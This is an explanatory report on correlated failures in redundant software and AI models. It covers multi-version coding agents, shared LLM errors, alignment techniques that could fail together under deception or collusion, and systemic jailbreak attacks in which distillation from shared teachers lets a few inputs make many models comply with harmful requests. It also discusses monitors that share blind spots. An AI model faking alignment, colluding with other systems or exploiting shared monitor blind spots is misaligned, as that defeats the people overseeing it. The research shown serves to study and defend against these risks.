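This result applies most clearly when one working version is enough, as in a reactor with two programs that can each order a shutdown. Majority votes are less predictable. Suppose three groups of inputs each make up 5% of the total. Program A fails on groups 1 and 2, program B on groups 2 and 3, and program C on groups 1 and 3. Each program fails on 10% of inputs, but the vote fails on 15%, because two of the three programs fail on each group.

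In practice, engineers rarely know which inputs a method makes harder. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini also warn in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that a very different method may produce a much less reliable program, which can cancel the benefit of the difference. Keeping teams apart also makes it harder to catch mistakes in the requirements, which every version would share. Airbus used several versions of its flight-control software in the A320, but Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it wanted its software and system engineers to talk freely and catch such mistakes.

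### The 1986 experiment with AI programmers

AI has made extra versions easier to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the missile-interceptor specification to coding agents, AI systems that write and test code on their own. They combined 23 models, running in five agent products, with three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests, and 27 of those programs passed a million more without failing.

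The other 21 programs did not fail independently. Two or more failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Most of these joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification required the programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many measured the circle through all three points, which can be much too large. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), a circle of radius 5 is big enough, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13.

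Using a different agent helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least one test, 65% of same-agent pairs failed exactly the same tests, compared with 55% of different-agent pairs. Changing the programming language did not eliminate shared failures either.

Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 possible votes among three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote. There were no failures in 68% of the votes, compared with 56% of the single programs. The remaining votes failed on about 416 tests each, and none on more than 419, so a vote tended either to work perfectly or to repeat the shared mistake in full.

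The fall in average failures from 387 to 131 overstates how much voting usually helped. One program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Without it, that average would be 173, and the average for a vote would be between 112 and 140. Voting mainly protected users from happening to choose the worst program. Choosing OpenAI's Codex would also have avoided that program, since none of the 11 Codex programs that passed the first 200 tests ever failed afterwards.

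### Which differences help?

A test on one specification can't show whether changing the model matters more than changing the language. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three kinds of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt, about 200,000 in all. The researchers discarded the 41% that failed any of three basic tests.

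They compared the remaining programs in pairs. If two programs each fail 3 of 10 tests, they would share 0.9 failures on average by chance. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance, and this rose to 72% on edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much of the ideal gain a vote delivered. The ideal gain is the improvement over the average member of the group if each program's failures were spread over the tests independently. Overall, votes of three achieved 43% of it and votes of five 44%, so adding two more versions made almost no difference. The type of variety mattered more:

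| What the versions share or vary | Three versions, all the same | Three versions, mixed | Five versions, all the same | Five versions, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 41% | 44% | 42% | 44% |

Mixing models clearly helps most, while rewording the prompt does very little. The best pairing for this purpose, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 59% with three versions and 69% with five.

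However, no combination beat the best model on its own. GPT-OSS passed every test 98% of the time, while the most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, did so 97% of the time. Correlated failure is only part of the reason. If a model that fails 2% of the time votes with two that each fail 12% of the time, the vote fails 1.9% of the time even when all three fail independently, so the weaker models add almost nothing. Any correlation can then make the vote worse than the best model alone.

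Programs that failed on different tests often contained the same underlying mistake. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same mistake of considering a grid's overall size and ignoring how its contents were arranged. Fixing one program's failures would therefore not show that the others had a different weakness. The twelve models were mostly small or already old by 2026, and newer ones may fail on different problems, but the study gives no reason to assume they fail independently.

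A second AI may therefore be a poor check on the first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends adding different kinds of checks, such as formal proofs and conventional tools that look for specific types of error. It also proposes a test of whether an AI reviewer is independent of the AI that wrote the code. If the reviewer misses 10% of flaws planted by somebody else but 30% of flaws the writing AI introduced, the two fail together three times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

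### Seven ways to align an AI

AI developers also combine methods, hoping that one will work where another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai compared seven techniques for alignment, or making an AI system behave as its developers intend.

Developers already use human feedback, where training rewards the kind of answers people rate highly, and AI feedback, where another model does the rating. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner. Representation engineering finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts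 for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined result.

The paper's main table sets these techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

| Condition | Techniques that could fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Scientist AI, amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
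| A model learns early on to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes wider misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
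| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and easy to combine, but they share five of the seven weaknesses, so a developer could add all three and gain little protection. Debate and representation engineering look like a better pair, because the only weakness they clearly share is the last of the seven. But nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model, let alone that it works in combination with representation engineering.

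These entries are Dung and Mai's judgements, not measurements. For example, they list AI feedback as vulnerable to narrow training mainly because it resembles human feedback. The original experiments mostly used OpenAI models, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI trained them with AI feedback. Dung and Mai are also inconsistent about amplification, which they mark in the table as not prone to deception or collusion but describe in the text as possibly prone to both. They call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain".

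Two techniques that share a weakness also don't always fail together. The table counts any chance of failure large enough to matter, whether 5% or 95%. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model learns to fake good behaviour, and that each of two techniques then fails half the time, independently of the other. Each technique alone fails 10% of the time, and both fail 5% of the time. That is five times the 1% expected under full independence, but adding the second technique still halves the risk. Faked behaviour acts here like a hard input in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

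Cost differs from the other conditions because other techniques can't make up for it. If a developer doesn't build Scientist AI because it is too expensive, the developer has one fewer layer of protection.

### How much did redundancy gain?

The answer depends on the comparison. The table below gives the average failure rate of a single program, the average for a vote of three, and the rate expected if failures had been independent. The 1986 averages come from *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000). The figures for independent failures in the first two rows follow from the programs' own failure rates, and the one for Nogueira and colleagues is approximate because they rounded their results.

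| Study | One program fails | Vote of three fails | Vote if failures were independent | Share of ideal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 698 per million tests | 37 per million | About 1 per million | 95% |
| Ron and colleagues | 387 per million tests | 131 per million | About 0.3 per million | 66% |
| Nogueira and colleagues | 12% of problems | 10% of problems | About 7% of problems | 43% |

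Voting made the 1986 programs 19 times as reliable on average, which is 95% of the ideal gain. But the vote failed over 30 times as often as it would have if the programs had failed independently. A customer choosing between one program and three would be pleased with the improvement, but a regulator who had approved the system on the assumption of independence would have greatly underestimated its failure rate. The percentages in the last column are only roughly comparable, because Nogueira and colleagues counted a whole problem as failed if a program got even one of its tests wrong.

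Voting did not outperform the best single program in any of the three studies. Six programs in 1986 and 27 in 2026 never failed, so no vote could improve on them. But they had passed the same number of acceptance tests as the faulty programs, and nobody could have identified them without running many more tests. Voting is most useful when developers cannot tell which program is best. When they can test the candidates thoroughly, as Nogueira and colleagues did, choosing the best one may be cheaper and safer.

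Voting should also be compared with spending the same money on a single program. The software researcher Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three ordinary versions would usually be more reliable than one excellent version. Littlewood and colleagues found that the data did not support this as a general rule. In NASA's experiment, voting among three programs cut failures by a factor of 2 to 64, depending on the operating conditions, and the gain was smallest where the individual programs were already most reliable.

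None of these comparisons is possible yet for alignment techniques. Dung and Mai give no failure rates for any technique, alone or in combination. To measure those rates, researchers would have to run several techniques on the same cases and count how often they fail together, as Knight and Leveson did with programs.

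## Do AI models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Researchers have counted how often hundreds of AI models fail together, much as Knight and Leveson did with programs. They mostly tested the models on the exam questions that developers use to compare them.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One is on the Hugging Face platform, and the other is Helm, from Stanford University. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer:

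| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Same wrong answer if both picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

When two models are both wrong, they are less likely to agree by chance on Hugging Face than on Helm, because most of Hugging Face's questions have ten options and Helm's have four. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance would predict. In the oddest case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

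Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. That rose to about 74% if each model was one standard deviation more accurate than average. A deployer who picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore get a pair whose mistakes are unusually alike.

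Comparing these results with the random rate makes them look worse than they are, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. Suppose that 70% of the people who get a question wrong choose option A, 20% choose B and 10% choose C. Two of them answering independently will give the same wrong answer 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). Accurate models also make their mistakes on harder questions, which may have more tempting wrong options. This could partly explain why models share more mistakes as accuracy rises.

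Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for accuracy in a different way. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree often, simply because they are usually both right. Their measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), removes this effect:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

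For questions with four options and models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, chance agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/3. Two models that are 90% accurate agree 81.3% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 88% of the time, κ is 0.36. Two models that are 50% accurate would agree on only a third of questions by chance, so the same 88% agreement gives a κ of 0.82. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that are almost undecided count as similar even if their top choices differ.

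By this measure too, more capable models made more similar mistakes. That is a problem for developers who use one model to grade another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large model from the Chinese developer Qwen marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51%.

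In weak-to-strong training, one of the alignment techniques that Dung and Mai compared, the stronger model gained more from its weaker supervisor when the two made different mistakes.

### Questions that defeat every model

A deployer with access to many models can combine them in several ways. It can take a vote, use a router that sends each question to the model most likely to get it right, or try a cheap model first and pass difficult questions to a stronger one. In each case the final answer comes from one of the models. If all of them are wrong, the final answer is wrong too. Writing β for the share of questions on which this happens gives a ceiling:

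accuracy of any vote or router ≤ 1 − β

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured β for 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models of June 2026 such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The main test used 330 competition mathematics problems with no options to choose from. All 67 models failed on 17 of them:

| Result on the mathematics problems | Share of problems |
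|---|---|
| Best single model is right | 83.6% |
| At least one model is right | 94.8% |
| Every model is wrong | 5.2% |
| Every model is wrong, as predicted from the average correlation between pairs | 2.1% |
| Every model is wrong, as predicted from each pair's own correlation | 2.3% |

Pairwise correlations led to predictions less than half as high as the true rate. An invented example shows how they can mislead. Two pools of three models answer 100 questions each:

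| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions each model gets wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Questions each pair gets wrong together | 10 | 10 |
| Questions all three get wrong | 10 | 0 |

In pool A, all three models fail the same ten questions, and each fails another ten that the other two get right. In pool B, whenever one model fails a question, exactly one of the others fails it too. The correlation between any two models is 0.375 in both pools, and no calculation that uses only pairs of models can distinguish the pools. But a router that always picked a model with the right answer, when there was one, would score 90% with pool A and 100% with pool B.

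Chen's predictions therefore need the further assumption that shared and individual causes of failure both vary smoothly, following a bell curve. Under that assumption, the chance that all the models fail drops with each added model and approaches zero. But a real pool may face a fixed set of problems that no member can solve. If 5% of problems are unsolvable for every model, β stays at 5% or more however many models join. The measurements fit this explanation, because the predictions were accurate for two models but increasingly too low as the pool grew.

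With only 17 joint failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, and is probably 1.7 to 3.4 times the first prediction. An earlier version of Chen's analysis put the gap at a factor of 32 because it used the ordinary correlation between right-or-wrong scores in a formula that needs the correlation between the underlying bell curves. Chen corrected the mistake and warns that other studies of language models often overlook this distinction.

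Choosing the right model for each problem could still improve results a lot, but it is hard to know which model to trust. The best model fails on 16.4% of the problems, and at least one other model solves each of more than two thirds of those. In a separate test with 15 models and easier questions, Chen tried four routers, which choose a model for each question. The best router captured 9% of the possible gain, which was not clearly different from zero. Another router, a language model given a summary of each model's strengths, sent every question to the model with the best overall score. Chen concludes that the wording of a question is little help in predicting which model will be right when they disagree.

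Multiple-choice questions can also hide joint failure, because at least one model usually guesses correctly. If 52 models each picked one of four options at random, the chance that all of them would get a given question wrong is less than one in a million. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right every time. Chen then removed the options from some of these questions and had the models write their own answers. All the models failed on the same 10 of these 79 questions, or 12.7%. A router can't recognise a lucky guess, so a ceiling measured on multiple-choice questions can be far too high for real work, where there are usually no options.

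### A vote on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%.

If the models had failed independently, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time. But when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so wrong answers often won the vote.

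The models' unequal quality also hurt the vote. The two weakest were right less than 60% of the time, but their votes counted as much as Gemini's. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and was about 10 points better than the average model. As with the 1986 programs, voting would have helped only a deployer who could not tell which model was best.

Chen's results support both explanations. On hard questions, a vote among three models scored on average 10 points lower than the best of the three, across all 455 possible trios from the 15-model pool. When Chen combined different models of similar quality, the mixture beat repeated answers from the best model by about 2.7 points. Combining different models can therefore help, but the gain is small and depends on having several models nearly as good as the best.

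At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions. Fifteen random guesses among four options would include the correct answer 98.7% of the time, so the figure is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' view that the group collectively knows the answer but voting fails to select it.

### Hard questions or shared blind spots?

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, argues that most joint failure happens because some questions are harder than others. Even models with nothing in common tend to fail on the same hard questions, as the programs do in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

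Suppose that two models answer 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. Each fails on 5% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones, and within each group their failures are independent:

| | 80 easy questions | 20 hard questions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model fails on | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Both fail on | 0.2 | 9.8 | 10 |

Two models that each fail on 18% of questions fail together on 10 questions in 100, a correlation of 0.46. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on about 3. The correlation is zero among the easy questions and zero among the hard ones, so differences in difficulty explain all of the overall correlation.

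Real questions don't come in two neat groups, so Zinner estimated the difficulty of each one with a standard method from educational testing, called item response theory. The chance that a model gets a question right is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose ability is 2 units lower has a 12% chance. The adjustment subtracts this expected result from the actual one and checks whether the remainders for two models still rise and fall together.

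In records covering 395 models and 27,842 questions, the median CAPA score was 0.498. After adjusting for question difficulty, the median correlation was −0.018, practically zero. The two figures are on different scales, so the drop does not measure exactly how much of the shared failure came from difficulty. Only about 4% of all possible model pairs had enough overlapping answers in the records. Zinner therefore gave ten models 1,500 new questions, and a small positive correlation of 0.068 remained between models from different families.

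Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, got a similar result using the same leaderboards as Kim and colleagues. When they allowed for question difficulty, the correlations shrank sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

Deployers may still care about the unadjusted figures, because an adjusted correlation near zero does not mean that a second model is an effective check. In the example above, a second model that checks the first will catch 8 of its 18 mistakes. It would catch about 15 if the overall failures were independent. The 10 mistakes it misses harm the company and its customers whether the questions were hard or the models had the same flaw.

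The right response to these failures depends on their cause, as the hardest Colombian questions show. Two of them asked about a government resolution that the models had not been given, and another depended on a court ruling more recent than their training data. For these, a deployer should supply the documents, since adding another model would probably not help. On other questions the right answer was "both" or "none", but the models tended to choose a specific option. That looks more like a shared habit, which a differently trained model or a human reviewer might not have. In one question, an answer misprinted a figure as "thirty percent (10%)".

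Statistical adjustment can't reliably separate these causes, because it estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own failures. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it will look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by analysing OpenAI's models alone. The models' answers appeared almost unrelated, although the models probably have a good deal in common. The relationship became visible when the researchers added models from other companies, some of which could answer the questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. They got the same result with 40 versions of one simple prediction method, which looked independent until they added other methods to the comparison.

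Jo and colleagues also proved that an adjustment with enough hidden factors can explain away any pattern of joint failure. A result near zero could therefore mean either that the models have little in common or that they are so alike that nobody can see what they share. They could not tell which was true of the proprietary models on Helm. The more varied Hugging Face models fell into two groups that matched their developers more closely than their abilities, which suggests that some of their shared failures come from a common origin.

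Models likely make the same mistakes partly because they share training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when several models trained on the same data can avoid failing together. Suppose 1% of loan applicants belong to a group that needs different treatment, and the training data contain 100 past applicants. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them belongs to the group. Every model trained on those data may then reject the same qualified people, however many models a bank trains. With 500 past applicants, the chance that the data contain no one from the group falls to 0.7%.

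Other mistakes depend on random choices during training. If each training run has an independent 30% chance of getting a given applicant wrong, three runs will all be wrong only 2.7% of the time. Retraining on the same data can therefore produce models that usefully differ in these random mistakes, but mistakes caused by gaps in the data can't be fixed without new data.

### Company names and writing habits

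The evidence suggests that having models from different companies is a poor guide to diversity, though buyers usually judge by it. Kim and colleagues and Chen both found that having the same developer made a small difference. On a mixed set of questions, Chen measured an average correlation of 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.46 between families. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

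Zinner grouped models that tended to fail together and checked whether the groups matched the models' developers. They matched about as well as chance would predict. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is chance, the score was 0.012 for 127 models from six developers and −0.071 for the ten models in the newer test. In the Colombian study, the groups reflected ability rather than developer. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to those of Gemini 3.1 Pro than to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is from the same company as Opus.

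Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for clues in the way models write. They collected repeated responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended requests and compared them with a file-compression program. Such a program saves space by finding repeated patterns. If two texts have many patterns in common, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one. Writing C for the compressed size, the distance between texts x and y is

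[C(x and y together) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If the texts compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and 1,500 bytes together, the distance is 0.42. If they compress to 1,900 bytes together, it is 0.75. Tieman and Markou also scrambled each response and measured the distances again so they could remove the effect of using the same characters equally often.

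They then checked how often each of the 703 pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. To allow for tempting wrong options, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two models would make the same mistake by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared mistakes averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for those with the least similar. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139.

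Models that wrote more differently from each other tended to fail together less often. The correlation between writing distance and joint failure was −0.216 after adjusting for ability and similarity of meaning, and it was negative on all ten tests. However, it accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation in how pairs rank, so writing habits could help a deployer narrow a long list of models but are a weak guide to any particular pair. The main analysis did not test company names as a competing predictor, so the claim that behaviour predicts joint failure better than company names is an inference from separate studies.

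A more direct method is to run the candidate models on questions from the deployer's own work and count how many questions every model gets wrong. If there are none in a representative set of 300, the true rate is probably below 1%. Most of the work is in finding 300 questions with reliable answers.

Changing models can still be worthwhile. In two tests, replacing one model service with another reduced shared failures more than giving models different sources of evidence did. Zinner had expected the opposite. But each replacement changed several things at once, so the benefit may not have come from changing companies.

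### When a better shared algorithm leaves its adopters worse off

The only harm considered so far is that a shared model makes mistakes another model might have caught. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that firms competing for the same people can also be worse off sharing an algorithm, even when it is more accurate than what each had before.

In their model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own evaluator instead, that evaluator's first choice would often still be available.

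In a simplified version, one candidate is outstanding and the rest are ordinary. Each firm's evaluator has an independent 60% chance of putting the outstanding candidate first, and otherwise overlooks that person completely. The algorithm has an 80% chance. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate:

| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
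|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own evaluator | 42% | 36% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, compared with 42% if neither had adopted it. The chance that one of the two firms hires the candidate is therefore 80% instead of 84%. It would be highest, at 92%, if only one firm used the algorithm.

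This is a negative network effect without any attacker. The algorithm's private benefit is 14 percentage points for the first adopter and 4 for the second. Because the second adopter still gains, adoption continues even though the total benefit for the pair has become negative.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, for any level of human accuracy some more accurate algorithm causes this problem. One condition is that when two equally accurate lists have different first choices, the first choice on each list is better on average than the second choice on the same list. The other is that a firm choosing second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate list. In the example, the problem occurs only if the algorithm's accuracy is between 75% and 84%. Below that range, the second firm would keep its evaluator, and above it, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm.

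The result also depends on competition. Two hospitals that use the same model to read scans do not compete for correct diagnoses, so a more accurate model helps both. Markets such as lending and investment are most like hiring, because one firm's choice removes an option for the next firm.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that critics have exaggerated the dangers of monoculture. Raghavan also worked on the 2021 paper. One of their objections is that separate evaluators do not make independent mistakes. Human recruiters, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. In the example above, the two evaluators would lose their advantage over the shared algorithm if the correlation between their mistakes were only about 0.17. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the mistakes of separate AI models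 would often be correlated too.

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that competition limits the damage. If other firms overlook good candidates, a firm can profit by using a different method to find them. They cite a proof that when firms choose their methods freely, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of the best possible. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also derives a limit on the loss in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. A guarantee of half is not very reassuring by itself, but the loss can be much smaller. In the example, the firms get 80% where the best arrangement would give 92%.

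Another argument is that a single shared algorithm could combine the information from many separate ones. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared algorithm that averaged every firm's estimate chose better candidates than separate algorithms did, and both chose better candidates than an ordinary shared algorithm. However, the firms' estimates in the simulations were equally accurate and had independent errors. The models in the Colombian study differed in accuracy and their errors were correlated, and combining them was worse than using the best one. Competing firms may also refuse to pool their information.

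Critics also worry that a shared algorithm will shut some people out of every job. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If all the firms use one model, 75% of applicants get no interviews. If each firm picks a model at random, about 20% get none, even though the models' errors are correlated. If each firm ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get none. Hedden and Raghavan reply that jobs matter more than interviews. With a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without one whether or not the firms share a model, although they may be different people.

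They do accept that monoculture can slow learning. If all recruiters rely on the same records, a good candidate who makes a poor first impression may never get a chance to correct it. In their simulations, people repeatedly chose between two options based on past results. Separate groups that kept their own records were more likely to discover which option was better, because an unlucky start in one group did not put off the others. A shared algorithm could provide the same benefit by sometimes recommending candidates it has little data on. But each recruiter would rather see the safest candidates and let others try the unknown ones, much as each CrowdStrike customer would rather let others install an update first.

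## Attacks that affect many AI systems at once

Exam questions can be used to measure how often models make the same mistakes by accident. Two models that seldom do so may still be vulnerable to the same malicious input, so these tests can miss the risk from an attacker who searches for inputs that work on both.

### Counting the inputs an attacker needs

The systemic adversarial robustness of a model pool, which Leo Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues introduced in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, is the fewest distinct inputs that together defeat a target share of the models, divided by the number of models. A model counts as defeated if at least one of the inputs works on it. With ten models and a 90% target, nine models have to fall:

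| What the attacker's best inputs can do | Inputs needed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One input defeats nine models | 1 | 0.1 |
| One defeats six and another defeats three more | 2 | 0.2 |
| Each defeats only one model | 9 | 0.9 |

If no set of inputs reaches the target, the score is 1. A low score means the models share weaknesses. The lowest possible score is 1 divided by the number of models in the pool, so 0.17 is the worst result for six models, but for 100 models the same score means the attacker needs 17 inputs.

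Developers usually test each model separately, which can hide a shared weakness. Suppose an attacker tries ten inputs on ten models. At first, each input defeats a different model. After developers change how they train the models, one input defeats all ten and the other nine defeat none. Each model still fails on one input in ten, so its robustness stays at 90%. But the attacker now needs one input instead of nine to defeat 90% of the models.

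### Digit readers with a shared teacher

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on small neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. They built three pools of 20 networks each. Networks in the first pool differed only in their random starting values. In the second, the training data and methods also varied, and the third added several network designs.

Each attack slightly changed an image so that a network read a different digit. When the attacker could make only very small changes, they needed substantially more distinct inputs against the pool with mixed designs than against the other two. The mixed pool kept its advantage when the attacker could make bigger changes. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of diversity, because the mixed pool also included better kinds of network. Its networks read 99.2% of digits correctly, compared with about 98%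 in the other pools.

The researchers then gave the 20 networks in the diverse pool extra training on 240,000 images, all labelled by a single "teacher" network. Defeating 85% of the pool then took substantially fewer inputs, although attacks on individual networks succeeded about as often as before. The networks still had different designs, but learning from the same teacher had given them more shared weaknesses.

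### Models trained on DeepSeek-R1 and Claude

Developers often train language models in similar ways. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. This is cheap and improves the student, and many developers use the same few teachers.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested a pool of six models, five from the Qwen family and one Llama, and another pool of eight models from five developers. They trained both pools on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and then on answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Before and after each step, they searched for inputs that would make the models comply with 100 harmful requests. A separate AI model judged whether each response was harmful. The table gives the average number of inputs needed per request:

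| Pool and target | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1 and Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, defeat half | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Six models, defeat all | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Eight models, defeat half | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Eight models, defeat all | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

After both rounds of training, a single input was nearly always enough to defeat three of the six models. As a teacher, DeepSeek-R1 did more damage to the pool of eight, while Claude did more to the pool of six.

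In a test on ten smaller models, training on DeepSeek-R1 reduced the models' individual robustness by 5.3% but reduced the pool's score for an 85% target by 15.0%. The difference shows how much of the change came from shared weakness. The pool's score also dropped earlier, after the models had seen only a twentieth of the training data. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) also found that distillation makes successful attacks transfer more easily between student and teacher.

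This affects how many deployers are worth attacking. Suppose that 100 deployers are divided evenly among the eight models, that each loses 1 unit to the attacker if its model is defeated, and that each input costs the attacker 20 units to find. With the original models, defeating the first half of the pool takes 2.0 inputs, which cost about 40 units and bring in 50. Defeating the second half takes another 3.4 inputs, which cost nearly 70 units and bring in 50, so the attacker stops. After both rounds of training, the second half takes 2.4 more inputs, which cost about 48 units, so the attacker continues. The deployers using those models lose their protection even if none of them has changed supplier.

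### How far to trust these scores

The scores are upper limits. The search picks the input that defeats the most models, sets those models aside and repeats, which can take more inputs than necessary. Suppose input A defeats models 1, 2, 4 and 5, input B defeats 1, 2 and 3, and input C defeats 4, 5 and 6. The search starts with A and then needs both B and C, although B and C would have been enough. It can also miss inputs that defeat models. Both errors make a pool look safer than it is, and they could distort the comparison if the search works better on trained models than on the originals.

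The main tests also assume that the attacker has full access to every model in the pool. That is realistic for open-weight models but not for hosted ones, whose inner workings companies keep secret. Another test used only the models' written answers and showed the same trend. This evidence is weaker because the researchers selected the harmful requests separately for the two groups, 25 for the original models and 22 for the trained ones.

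Extra training can also weaken a model's own safeguards, whichever model is the teacher. A better comparison would train each model in a second pool with a different teacher. If that pool's score fell as much, the shared teacher would not be the cause. The six models in the smaller pool also started with no safety training, so their results may not apply to commercial products with several layers of protection.

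Deployers who use AI to monitor other AI systems face the same problem. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* proves, within its model, that adding more monitors built on the same foundation model does not cover the blind spot they share. Suppose 5% of attacks fall into this blind spot and each monitor misses 5% of the rest at random. One monitor misses 9.8% of attacks, two miss 5.2%, and ten still miss 5.0%. Two monitors with unrelated blind spots would miss about 1%.

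### Messages that spread between agents

The attacker in these tests has to send an input to each model. With AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, this may not be necessary, because the agents may pass a harmful message to one another.

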